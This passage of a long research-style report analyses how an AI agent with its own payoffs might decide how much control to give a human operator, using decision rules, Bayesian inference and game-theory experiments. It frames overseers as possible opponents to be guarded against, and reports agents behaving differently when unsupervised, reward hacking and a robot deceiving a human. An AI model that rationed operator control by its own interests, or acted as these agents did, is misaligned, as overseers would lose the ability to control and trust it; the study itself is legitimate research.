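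Several papers use rules between the optimistic and pessimistic extremes. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) has the leader assign a probability θ to the follower's cooperation and average the two cases with that weight, which is Hurwicz's rule applied only to the follower's best responses. *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach* (2020) lets the leader hold any probability distribution over those responses. Its special cases include optimism, pessimism and a neutral belief that all the responses are equally likely. According to *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022), intermediate cases arise when the leader doesn't know how cooperative the follower is. Most work in the field assumes the optimistic case, which suits a follower who has no reason to cause harm.

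### Using the correlation to limit the worst case

An agent can also keep the worst-case rule and use what it knows about interests to rule out some responses. Suppose it knows that the operator is rational but doesn't know the operator's utilities. It does know the correlation between those utilities and its own payoffs across the three responses, weighted by the usual 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. For each action, it can work out which responses could be the operator's favorite given that correlation, and plan for the worst of those (own calculation).

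Under Open, opposing can be the operator's favorite response only if the correlation is below about 0.29. At that limit, the operator likes opposing and helping equally and ignoring less. Ignoring can be the favorite only if the correlation is below about 0.76. Above that, the operator is certain to help and Open is worth 14. Under Routine, the operator will oppose only if the correlation is below about −0.22. The agent should therefore choose Guarded below −0.22, Routine between −0.22 and 0.76, and Open above 0.76.

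The worst-case rule now selects each of the three actions at some level of alignment, as the attitude parameter did, even though the agent still assumes the worst response it could expect from the operator. Under this rule, the agent needs a higher level of alignment than under the mean rule before it gives the operator full control. But the guarantee depends on the operator being rational. If an operator with a correlation of 0.9 makes a single mistake, the agent can still lose 10.

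Researchers have applied the same idea to reward hacking in AI systems. Reward hacking happens when a system is trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, and gets a high proxy reward while doing worse by the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the system plan for the worst true reward among those with a given correlation to the proxy. This produces a penalty on the proxy reward that depends on the correlation and on how far the system's behavior has moved from that of an earlier reference version. If the assumed correlation is correct, the resulting objective is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference, so a system that makes the bound positive has improved by the true reward.

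The penalty for moving away is necessary because a correlation describes only the situations in which it was measured. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the correlation under a base policy, meaning the system's behavior before it starts to optimize the proxy. Two rewards may agree closely on what the base policy does and disagree elsewhere. Even a low positive correlation can be enough in a favorable environment, since for any value between 0 and 1 the paper constructs at least one case in which maximizing a lower bound of this kind leads to the best policy for the true reward. For an agent dealing with a human, the base policy is whatever the agent has done so far. A correlation measured over fifty jobs under Routine applies to a fifty-first, but the agent has less reason to rely on it for its first job under Open.

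## What past interaction reveals about a human's interests

The rules in the last section all require some measure of alignment. An agent can rarely observe the human's utilities, so it has to estimate that measure from the human's past behavior. The estimate can help only if people treat others better when their interests align.

### Do shared interests predict cooperation?

Experimental economists have tested this link in games whose payoffs the players can see. They call the correlation between the players' payoffs a game's harmony. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) summarizes experiments that Zizzo ran with Jonathan Tan. In one, participants played well-known games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, a coordination game and three trust games, where one player relies on the other to return a favor. In another, the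 researchers drew the payoffs at random. They then compared each game's harmony with its average cooperation rate.

| Games | Correlation between harmony and average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Well-known games | above 0.8 |
| Random games | above 0.55 |
| Ten games with three actions each, eight of them random | 0.579 to 0.627 |

The correlation between harmony and cooperation ranged from 0.557 to 0.962, depending on the dataset and the definition of cooperation. Harmony therefore accounts for between 31% and 93% of the variance in cooperation between games (own calculation, from the squared correlations). The definition matters because a random game has no action that everyone would call cooperative. A researcher can define cooperation by the outcome with the highest total payoff or the one with the highest product of payoffs, which may differ.

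Other reports on this research give similar figures. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2002) finds that harmony explains two thirds or more of the variation across a set of well-known games. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games* (2007), Zizzo and Tan could explain around half after separating their data by experiment, country and what participants had already learned. In 2011 they again found support for the measure in both well-known and random games. Harmony also explains some 80% of the variation in an older, independent dataset, the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965. But an agent will mostly meet situations that nobody designed, so the lower figures for random games are probably the better guide.

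Zizzo offers several explanations for the link. Players may behave as if they put some weight on the other player's payoff, which raises the correlation between what they each care about. He proves that with enough weight, the outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, a weight of two thirds is enough and raises the correlation from −0.69 to +0.64 (own calculation). Players may also treat a harmonious game like the coordination games they already know, or think of themselves as a team and each do their part. In *Harmony of Games in Normal Form*, he suggests that a game's description may affect cooperation by changing how harmonious the game seems.

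None of these experiments tested inferring payoffs from behavior, which is what the agent has to do. The researchers knew the payoffs and used them to predict behavior. The correlations also describe averages over many people, so they can be high even if individuals in the same game differ widely.

The prediction can fail badly even when the payoffs are known. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits an experiment that J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and colleagues published in 1960. In the game they called H4, a player earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each cell gives the player's own payoff, then the other's.

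| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoff correlation is +0.6 (own calculation), and anyone who wants more money should cooperate. Yet at least one player defected in 72% of plays. If the players chose independently and at the same rate, each defected about 47% of the time (own calculation).

Minas and Scodel thought their participants partly wanted to beat the other player. Someone who defects against a cooperator gives up 1 but finishes ahead by 3 to 1. If players cared only about the difference between their payoffs, H4 would be a zero-sum game. An agent that mistook the money for their utilities would then estimate a correlation of +0.6 when the true correlation was −1. The 2026 essay concedes that some participants may simply have been confused, since early experimenters didn't routinely check that people understood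 the payoffs.

The essay also considers players who don't mind being ahead but dislike being behind. If such a player subtracts the other player's full lead from their own payoff, cooperating is better than defecting only when the other cooperates more than half the time. So a player may defect because they doubt the other will cooperate, and not only because they want to win.

### Working backwards from behavior

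An agent can use Bayes' rule to infer a human's interests from their past responses. In the running example, suppose the operator is either aligned, and will choose the best response for the agent, or opposed, and will choose the worst. The agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the operator is aligned. It also has a record of small favors it has asked for. Aligned people grant such favors with probability 0.8, while opposed people still grant them with probability 0.3, perhaps because refusing would be awkward.

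Each favor granted multiplies the odds that the operator is aligned by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so after n favors and no refusals they are:

0.25 × (8/3)ⁿ

The next table shows what the mean rule then selects when opposition under Open causes the usual loss of 10, and when it causes much larger losses (own calculation).

| Favors granted | Probability that the operator is aligned | Choice if Open can lose 10 | Choice if Open can lose 100 | Choice if Open can lose 1,000 |
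|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Guarded | Guarded | Guarded |
| 1 | 0.40 | Guarded | Guarded | Guarded |
| 2 | 0.64 | **Open** | Routine | Routine |
| 3 | 0.83 | Open | Routine | Routine |
| 4 | 0.93 | Open | **Open** | Routine |
| 6 | 0.99 | Open | Open | Routine |
| 7 | 0.996 | Open | Open | **Open** |

The agent needs two favors to justify full control if it can lose 10, four if it can lose 100, and seven if it can lose 1,000. Each favor multiplies the odds, so a loss ten times larger requires only two or three more favors. A refusal divides the odds by 3.5, so it outweighs a favor. After two favors and one refusal, the agent returns to Guarded and needs another favor before it chooses Open.

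These small numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. An agent that gives full control after two favors is wrong about the operator 36% of the time, and it accepts this only because the gain of 14 is larger than the loss of 10. The example also assumes that an aligned operator never opposes a job by accident. If the loss is 1,000 and an aligned operator makes that mistake 1% of the time, no number of favors would justify Open, because even if the agent is certain that the operator is aligned, Open is worth 3.86 and Routine 4.95.

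### Opponents who act like friends

The most important assumption is that opposed people grant favors less often than aligned ones. But an opponent who wants full control of the machine has a good reason to be as helpful as an aligned person until they get it. The table shows how many favors the agent needs as opponents get better at imitating aligned people, if aligned people still grant 80% of favors (own calculation).

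| Share of favors that opposed people grant | Needed if Open can lose 10 | Needed if Open can lose 100 | Needed if Open can lose 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 70% | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| 79% | 124 | 302 | 485 |
| 80% | never enough | never enough | never enough |

At 80%, a friend and an opponent are equally likely to do a favor, so the probability stays at 0.2 however many favors the agent records. The waiting operator described earlier, who behaves well until given full control, is this kind of opponent.

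Even if only a few opponents imitate friends, they limit how much the agent can learn from past favors. Suppose the 80% prior probability of opposition consists of 76% for open opponents, who grant 30% of favors, and 4% for imitators, who grant 80%. A long run of favors rules out the open opponents but leaves the odds between friends and imitators at 0.20 to 0.04, so the probability that the operator is aligned cannot rise above 83%. That is enough to justify Open if the agent can lose 10, but not if it can lose 100. For a loss of 1,000, the prior probability of imitation would have to be below about 0.2% (own calculation). The agent can't learn that prior from the record, so it needs another source, such as what it knows about operators in general.

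An opponent's incentive to imitate also grows faster than the evidence the agent asks for. Suppose an opponent gives up 1 for each favor and gains whatever the agent loses under Open. When the loss is 10, the opponent gives up 2 over two favors to gain 10. When the loss is 1,000, it gives up 7 over seven favors to gain 1,000. To remove the net gain from imitation, each favor would have to require the opponent to give up at least 5 in the first case and about 143 in the second (own calculation). Small favors are therefore weak evidence when the stakes are large. A favor is much stronger evidence if an opponent would have lost too much by granting it.

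The same problem arises when people test machines. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built simple grid-based worlds for testing AI agents, one of which they compare to the scandal over diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. In this world, a program has to reach a goal, and a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the program can see whether the supervisor is there. It loses 30 points for stepping on the tile, but only when the supervisor is present. Both of the learning algorithms tested took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, so no amount of data from the supervised episodes would have revealed that they took it.

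Leike and colleagues mention random inspection as one remedy, so that the party under observation can never be sure that nobody is watching. For the agent with an operator, this would mean making important jobs look like unimportant ones. The agent can disguise the content of a job this way, but the operator will probably notice when the agent gives them full control.

### When the stakes or the situation change

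People may respond differently to a new situation even if they have never tried to deceive anyone. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had participants play eight versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The second player is in the operator's position. Most second players changed their strategy from game to game, contrary to a simple theory that divides them into fixed types. For example, few were conditional cooperators, who cooperate if and only if the first player does, in all eight games.

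Second movers were more likely to be conditional cooperators when they had less to gain from defecting, and when defecting would have hurt the first mover more. An agent that moves from Routine to Open may change both amounts. Full control probably gives a selfish operator more to gain, which makes opposition more likely, but it also lets the operator do the agent more harm, which may make a decent person hold back. So the agent can't be sure whether opposition will become more or less likely. It can still learn how a particular operator weighs the two amounts if both varied enough across its past jobs.

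### Few observations, and chosen ones

Estimating a correlation takes much more data than telling two types of people apart. Suppose an agent knows both sides' payoffs from twelve past outcomes and calculates a correlation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83 (own calculation, assuming independent outcomes and roughly normal payoffs). In the last section's normal model, that interval corresponds to Hurwicz weights on the best case from 0.45 to 0.92. In the running example, Hurwicz's rule switches from Guarded to Open at a weight of 0.54, so twelve outcomes don't settle the choice.

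How the agent got its observations can matter as much as how many it has. Suppose the operator had five chances to grant a favor and picks two cases in which they did to show the agent. If the agent treats these as the whole record, the odds of alignment rise by a factor of about 7, and it chooses Open. But an opposed operator grants at least two favors in 47% of such histories and an aligned one in 99%, so the odds should rise only by a factor of 2.1. That brings the probability of alignment to 0.34, and the agent should stay with Guarded (own calculation). If the operator picked the two cases from ten chances, they would be almost no evidence of alignment.

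The agent can also bias its own records by asking for favors only when it expects to get them, or by refusing to deal with an operator after one bad experience.

### When the human is learning about the agent

People also respond to what they believe about the agent, and those beliefs change as they watch it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a human and a robot carry plates to a table. Both want as many plates there as possible, but each would rather have the other carry them. In each of two rounds, only one of them can carry plates, and no more than two at once. Each earns 1 for every plate on the table at the end and loses an amount that rises with the square of the number it carries in a round. The deduction for carrying a single plate is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human.

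The human knows their own cost but may not know the robot's. The table gives the plates carried in each round and the final payoffs.

| What the human believes | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Unsure of the cost and takes the robot's actions at face value | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
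| Fairly sure that the cost is low and suspects a trick | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

In the second row, the robot brings one plate although it could easily bring two. The human concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, estimates its cost at about 0.67 instead of 0.2, and brings two plates in the next round. The robot gains 0.4 from the deception, and the human's payoff falls by half.

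The human has the same interests in all three rows, but an observer who counted plates would call the human in the second row helpful and the others lazy. A robot that judged this way would treat the result of its own deception as evidence of alignment, and the help would probably end when the human found out. In H4, too, a player's opinion of the other could determine whether they defected. So before an agent infers what a human wants, it needs some idea of what the human believed about the agent at the time.

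Most of these problems would be smaller if the agent could watch the human for long enough in enough different situations, but more observation doesn't solve the problem created by human error.

### Mistakes and motives

An operator who has opposed every job so far may want the jobs to fail, may want them to succeed but be misreading a button, or may press the same button every day without thinking. All three explanations fit the record equally well.

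Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

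Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behavior. The proof takes one line. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces this behavior whatever the person wants, so the pair fits. Three other pairs show how different the explanations can be:

- The person wants nothing at all and acts out of habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
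- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three explanations above are among the simplest available, because a program can build each of them from the behavior with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of a human, with goals, skills and particular biases, takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account adds almost no length, since the program needs only a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. The program for a well-meaning person who sometimes fails is therefore about as long as the one for a malicious person who fails in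 exactly the opposite way.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has yet defined precisely.

They also describe how badly the ambiguity could affect an agent that wants to serve the person. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, the person might want one of two settings and hate the other, while the agent doesn't know which is which (own example). If the agent tosses a coin, its expected regret is half the largest possible regret, and no other choice has a better worst case.

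The result matters less to an agent with goals of its own. In the running example, the agent's payoff depends on what the operator does, so it loses the same 10 whether an opponent or a confused friend presses the button. If the agent could predict the operator's behavior in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, it could choose its best action without knowing what the operator wants.

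Real agents, though, have seen only some situations and have to extrapolate to the rest, where the explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the agent fixes the labels on a confusing control panel (own example).

| Explanation of past opposition | Likely response after the agent fixes the labels |
|---|---|
| The operator wants the jobs to fail | Keeps opposing |
| The operator wants them to succeed but misread the labels | Starts to help |
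| The operator acts out of habit | Presses the same button as before |

An agent that treated every harmful response as hostile would never bother with the labels and would lose a well-meaning operator's help, while one that treated them all as mistakes would keep making things easier for an opponent.

#### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about a person's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't establish. They point out that people judge one another's irrationality all the time and often agree, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

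The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so their mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If so, harm that becomes more frequent as the stakes rise suggests intent, although the agent may have to suffer a large loss to find out. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If an aligned operator misreads a label five times in a row, the five refusals come from one mistake, but the Bayesian agent above would count them separately and lower the probability of alignment from 20% to about 0.05% (own calculation). Armstrong and Mindermann describe researchers who instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences.

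An agent can also make assumptions about what the person is able to do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes that they could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, because many other movements would have spilled less. If it compares their movement only with similar or clumsier ones, it can infer that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

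The robot will never know exactly what the person can do, so it matters which way it errs. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational human, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities can become certain of the wrong goal. If it underestimates them, at worst it learns nothing. Waiting to see everything the person can do takes too long. In their example with only two possible movements, tilting the cup and flipping it over, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

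The same applies to the operator. If the panel allows them only to ignore a job or oppose it, ignoring it is the most helpful response available, and the agent should count it in their favor. Learning nothing is safe only if the agent started out cautious. If its prior probability of alignment was 0.2, it stays with Guarded, but if the prior was 0.6, it would give the operator full control.

Researchers can sometimes design a situation that rules out some of the possible explanations for a person's choices. People in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas sometimes cooperate too little, but it is hard to call this a mistake, because they may distrust the other player, dislike risk, care about the other's payoff or find the game too complicated. *Facing the Grim Truth* has participants play against a robot that they know will cooperate until they defect once and will then defect forever. They have no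 reason to wonder what the robot will do or to be kind to it, so their choices are better evidence of how well they reason. An agent could similarly tell the human exactly how it will respond to each action. If the human believes it, this would rule out explanations based on false beliefs about the agent.

### Friend and foe in a test environment

In 2017 Leike and colleagues, including Ortega and Legg, also published an early test of whether a learning program can adapt to friendly and hostile intentions. The program enters one of three rooms, each with a reward in one of two boxes. In the green room, a friend predicts the program's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the other box. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. As with Ortega and Legg's gambling machines, the program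 should stick to one choice with the friend and choose unpredictably with the foe.

The researchers tried two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned partly random strategies and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend and usually in the white room, but it dealt with the foe by accident. Like many learning programs, it made some random moves to explore. It learned to walk into a wall until one of these moves took it left or right, which made its choice of box unpredictable. This worked until the researchers, following their original plan, reduced the random moves to 1% by the end of training.

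The researchers trained a separate program for each room, so no program had to work out which kind of room it was in. The test shows that one algorithm can learn the right response to a friend and to a foe when it gets a million steps of practice with each. An agent with a new operator has to identify the operator's attitude first, and it may have only a few jobs to do that.

The agent's strategy in the three rooms also affects what it learns. If it always opens the same box, it soon gets the reward nearly every time from a friend, almost never from a foe, and half the time in the white room. A few rounds are then enough to tell the rooms apart, though the agent loses some rewards if the other side is a foe. If it tosses a coin each time, it gets the reward half the time in all three rooms, so its results can't show which one it is in (own observation).

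## What too much caution and too much trust cost

An agent that can't tell whether a human's interests align with its own can still work out how bad each kind of mistake would be. The usual measure is regret, the payoff lost compared with the best action for the response that occurred. The next table gives the regret in every case of the running example.

| Action | Human opposes | Human ignores | Human helps | Largest regret |
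|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 0 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Routine | 3 | 0 | 9 | **9** |
| Open | 13 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. This minimax-regret rule selects Routine. Like the worst-case rule, it needs no probabilities, but it counts the gains an agent gives up. The minimax-regret rule switches to Open as soon as help under Open is worth more than 18 (own calculation), while the worst-case rule would still select Guarded if that help were worth 140 instead of 14.

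Minimax regret also handles disasters that the agent can't prevent better. If the operator might smash the machine, as in the earlier example, all three actions have a regret of 0 for that response, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Under this rule, adding an option the agent won't choose can change its choice among the others, which is a well-known defect. Suppose the agent can also insure the job against interference, for a payoff of 12 if the operator opposes and −8 otherwise (own example). Insurance has a largest regret of 22, so the agent won't choose it. But with insurance available, the best payoff against opposition rises from 3 to 12, and so does Routine's regret. Guarded's largest regret is still 11, so the agent switches from Routine to Guarded.

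Someone who accepts the rule can reply that going without insurance is a bigger mistake once insurance is available. That is a fair description of regret, but the rule still lets anyone who controls the agent's list of options manipulate its choices. The worst-case, median and mean rules don't have this problem, because each scores an action using only that action's row.

The regret table also assumes that the operator would respond the same way to every action. But an operator might oppose a job under Routine and help if the agent gave them full control, which would make Routine's regret 14. Another might help under Routine and oppose under Open, which would make Open's regret 15. Guarded's regret never exceeds 11, so if every such combination is possible, the minimax-regret rule selects Guarded (own calculation). The case for Routine therefore depends on the operator having a fairly stable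 attitude.

### Expecting too much of a partner

How much an agent loses by misjudging someone's competence depends on whether that person is on its side. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The table combines both games (own arrangement). The agent moves first and the human second, and the entries are the agent's payoffs.

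| Agent's move | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

If the human wants the agent to do badly, the agent can expect 1 from going left and 3 from going right, so it goes right. If the human then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. If the human wants the agent to do well, the agent can expect 8 from going left and 7 from going right, so it goes left. If the human then makes a mistake, the agent gets 1, the lowest payoff in the table.

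Expecting the human to play optimally is thus the most cautious assumption in a competitive game and the most trusting one in a collaborative game. An agent that followed the worst-case rule would go right in both. In the collaborative game, it would then get 1 less than it otherwise would if the human chooses well and 2 more if the human doesn't, so caution improves its average result only if the human errs more than a third of the time (own calculation).

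Carroll and colleagues tested the collaborative case in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. They play in five kitchens that require different kinds of coordination. In one, the players easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can serve a soup alone.

Two of the agents had trained without human data, one by playing with itself and the other by playing with a population of similar programs. A third had trained with a human model, a program that imitated recorded games between people. There were only about 16 recordings per kitchen, and the researchers set some aside to build a second human model for testing. With this second model as a partner, the two agents trained without human data scored far lower than they did with agents like themselves. They struggled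 even to match a program that simply copied people.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over the agent trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a population (p < 0.01).

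The agents' mistakes came from expecting people to share their habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent trained with itself used only the top one. It would wait for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

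The human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them, which the test model couldn't do. If so, the scores with real people understate the harm from the wrong assumption, because the human partners made up for part of it.

Relying on a human model is also risky. In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tested agents that planned ahead using a model of their partner. These agents did well when the model was exact, but when it was slightly wrong they got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

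Alternatively, training with a human model may help only because the model behaves erratically and so leads the agent into more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because the agent trained with a population should also have seen more situations and still did badly. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by adding to the training situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They found that a lack of such situations explains most of the failures with new partners, and concluded that the original game isn't a suitable test of coordination with strangers. An agent may therefore fail with a person because it never trained on the situations that person creates, rather than because it overestimated the person's skill.

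More recent methods give the agent more variety in training, and they have done better in most tests with people. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), agents trained with varied behavior settings delivered more dishes with people than agents trained only with themselves did, in every kitchen except the one where neither player can serve alone. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with many imperfect partners also helped in a study with 40 people. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AI agents, because some participants had played the game much more than others.

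Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, so that it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Its agent scored significantly higher with people than all the earlier methods in the comparison. It also did best on average with AI partners in the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in them.

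Researchers also have to decide how to weigh the agent's scores with different training partners. An agent that maximizes its average score follows the mean rule. Training against the hardest partners is closer to the worst-case rule, but a completely hostile partner would refuse to cook, and the agent would learn nothing about teamwork. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines adversarial training with a generative model of partners, which can keep the difficult partners within the range of plausible teammates.

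Training for the average can be hard to beat. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that works out its partner's strategy and adapts to it. With AI partners, it scored highest in most kitchens. But where neither player could serve alone, an agent trained for the best result with a population of partners did better.

### Expecting too much of an attacker

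In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can't hurt the agent, but most conflicts aren't zero-sum. A burglar who picks the wrong house may find little worth stealing and still leave the owner with an expensive door to replace.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, measured the losses from such mistakes in games based on airport security. Los Angeles International Airport used a program called DOBSS to schedule its patrols. DOBSS chooses how often to guard each target by assuming that attackers know these frequencies and always pick the best target for themselves. Like the optimistic leader in bilevel optimization, it also assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one that is best for the defender.

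In the experiments, the airport's eight terminals became eight doors with treasure behind them. Three pirates guarded the doors, choosing their positions at random according to one of several plans, and each participant picked one door to rob. At one door, for example, the participant gained 3 and the pirates lost 5 if the robbery succeeded, while the participant lost 3 and the pirates gained 1 if it failed. Participants saw all the payoffs. Before choosing, they either watched the pirates for 0, 5 or 20 rounds or learned the exact probability of a guard at each door.

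In total, 218 people played 2,960 games. Those in the main trials were engineering students, who started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and earned about $13 on average.

The researchers designed a rival program, COBRA, to allow for human error. It assumes that attackers may choose any door whose value to them is within 2.5 points of the best, and plans for whichever of these doors is worst for the pirates. COBRA can also allow for anchoring, the tendency of people with little information to assume that the guards are equally likely to be anywhere. The next table compares three plans for one set of payoffs when participants knew the guard probabilities. The range for maximin was calculated for this report from the plan's expected payoff at each door.

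| Plan for the pirates | Payoff expected | Participants who chose a door at least that good for the pirates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS (perfectly rational attacker) | 0.39 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA (near-rational attacker, with anchoring) | −0.30 | 95% | **−0.33** |
| Maximin (any door) | −1.63 | 100% | −1.63 to −1.00 |

DOBSS relied on attackers choosing one particular door, but only one participant in eight chose it. At two of the other doors, the pirates lost more than 4.5 on average from a robbery attempt. The maximin plan would have been better than DOBSS whatever the participants did, but it spread the guards over every door, including doors few people would choose. COBRA also guarded against the worst case, but only among choices that made some sense for the attacker. This resembles the earlier method of using a correlation to limit the worst case.

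COBRA's advantage depended on the payoffs. When Pita and colleagues combined the results for the two payoff sets in which an attacker's deviations could do the most harm, one version of COBRA significantly outperformed every other plan whenever participants had some information about the guards. In a third set, where deviations did less harm, DOBSS was significantly better than the other plans with fully informed participants. A later version of COBRA scored −1.35 with 40 new participants, against −1.5 for DOBSS, but the researchers had tried a new setting after seeing the first result. In a fourth, zero-sum set, DOBSS, maximin and COBRA without anchoring are the same plan, and an attacker's mistakes can only help the defender.

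The most successful version of COBRA made an allowance for anchoring that suited participants who had watched five rounds. The researchers expected it to do poorly with better-informed participants, but it did well. They suggest that people struggle to evaluate complicated guard probabilities even when they know them exactly. This is plausible, but it means the trials support making some allowance for error more clearly than any particular amount.

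By 2011 researchers were also testing BRQR, a method that assumes attackers are noisily rational and maximizes the defender's mean payoff. In trials where attackers had seen little of the guards' behavior, it still looked potentially better than COBRA. Planning on the mean may therefore be safer with a good enough model of human behavior than it was with DOBSS, which also maximized a mean but used a poor model.

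### When the partner is a machine

An agent with excellent data about how people treat one another may still be wrong about how they will treat it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expect AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperate less with them in return. They ran nine experiments with five games, according to a summary from the NOMIS Foundation. People withheld cooperation only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents.

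*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the American data with new experiments in Japan. Each of the 604 American and 600 Japanese participants played a single game with either a human or an AI agent.

In one game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. A second player who cooperates gives both 70, while a selfish one takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. An agent playing first should therefore trust the second player if the chance of cooperation is above 3/7, or about 43%. The next table shows how often second players cooperated after being trusted, and what trust would earn the first player on average (own calculation).

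| Country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent | Mean payoff to a human from trusting | Mean payoff to an AI agent from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% | 52.5 | 23.8 |
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 46.2 | 39.2 |

An AI agent that learned from games between Americans would expect 52.5 from trusting the second player but get 23.8, less than the 30 it could have had for certain. In Japan, trusting would still be the better choice. Second players in the United States cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans, while in Japan the difference was not statistically significant. Second players in Japan also cooperated with AI agents significantly more than those in the United States did.

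The two countries also differed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Americans cooperated with humans 49% of the time and with AI agents 36%. In Japan, the rates were 41% with humans and 42% with AI agents.

The points were the same whoever the partner was, so a correlation between them would not have revealed any of this. The difference seems to come from how people feel about the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. If guilt helps keep people from exploiting each other, a human has different utilities when dealing with an agent that doesn't cause guilt. The agent should then treat data on how people behave with each other as weak evidence, and rely more on how they have treated similar machines.

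These games had a single round, so participants had no reason to protect a relationship with the agent. The researchers told them only that the AI was "being developed" to care about outcomes in a similar way to humans. The Japanese experiments took place in 2021, and people who have since grown used to AI systems may treat them differently.

Even so, the results suggest that people can exploit an agent because it is predictable. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, warns that people will take advantage of a robot they know will always cooperate. If drivers never let self-driving cars into traffic, she says, those cars will form traffic jams of their own. Azaria's car that stops for every pedestrian has the same problem.

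### Costs that build up over time

When Americans played the trust game with other humans, 25 of 98 first players stopped at once and took 30 points. They could have earned 52.5 on average by trusting, but stopping ended the game before the second player could respond, so they couldn't learn from the result that they had been too cautious.

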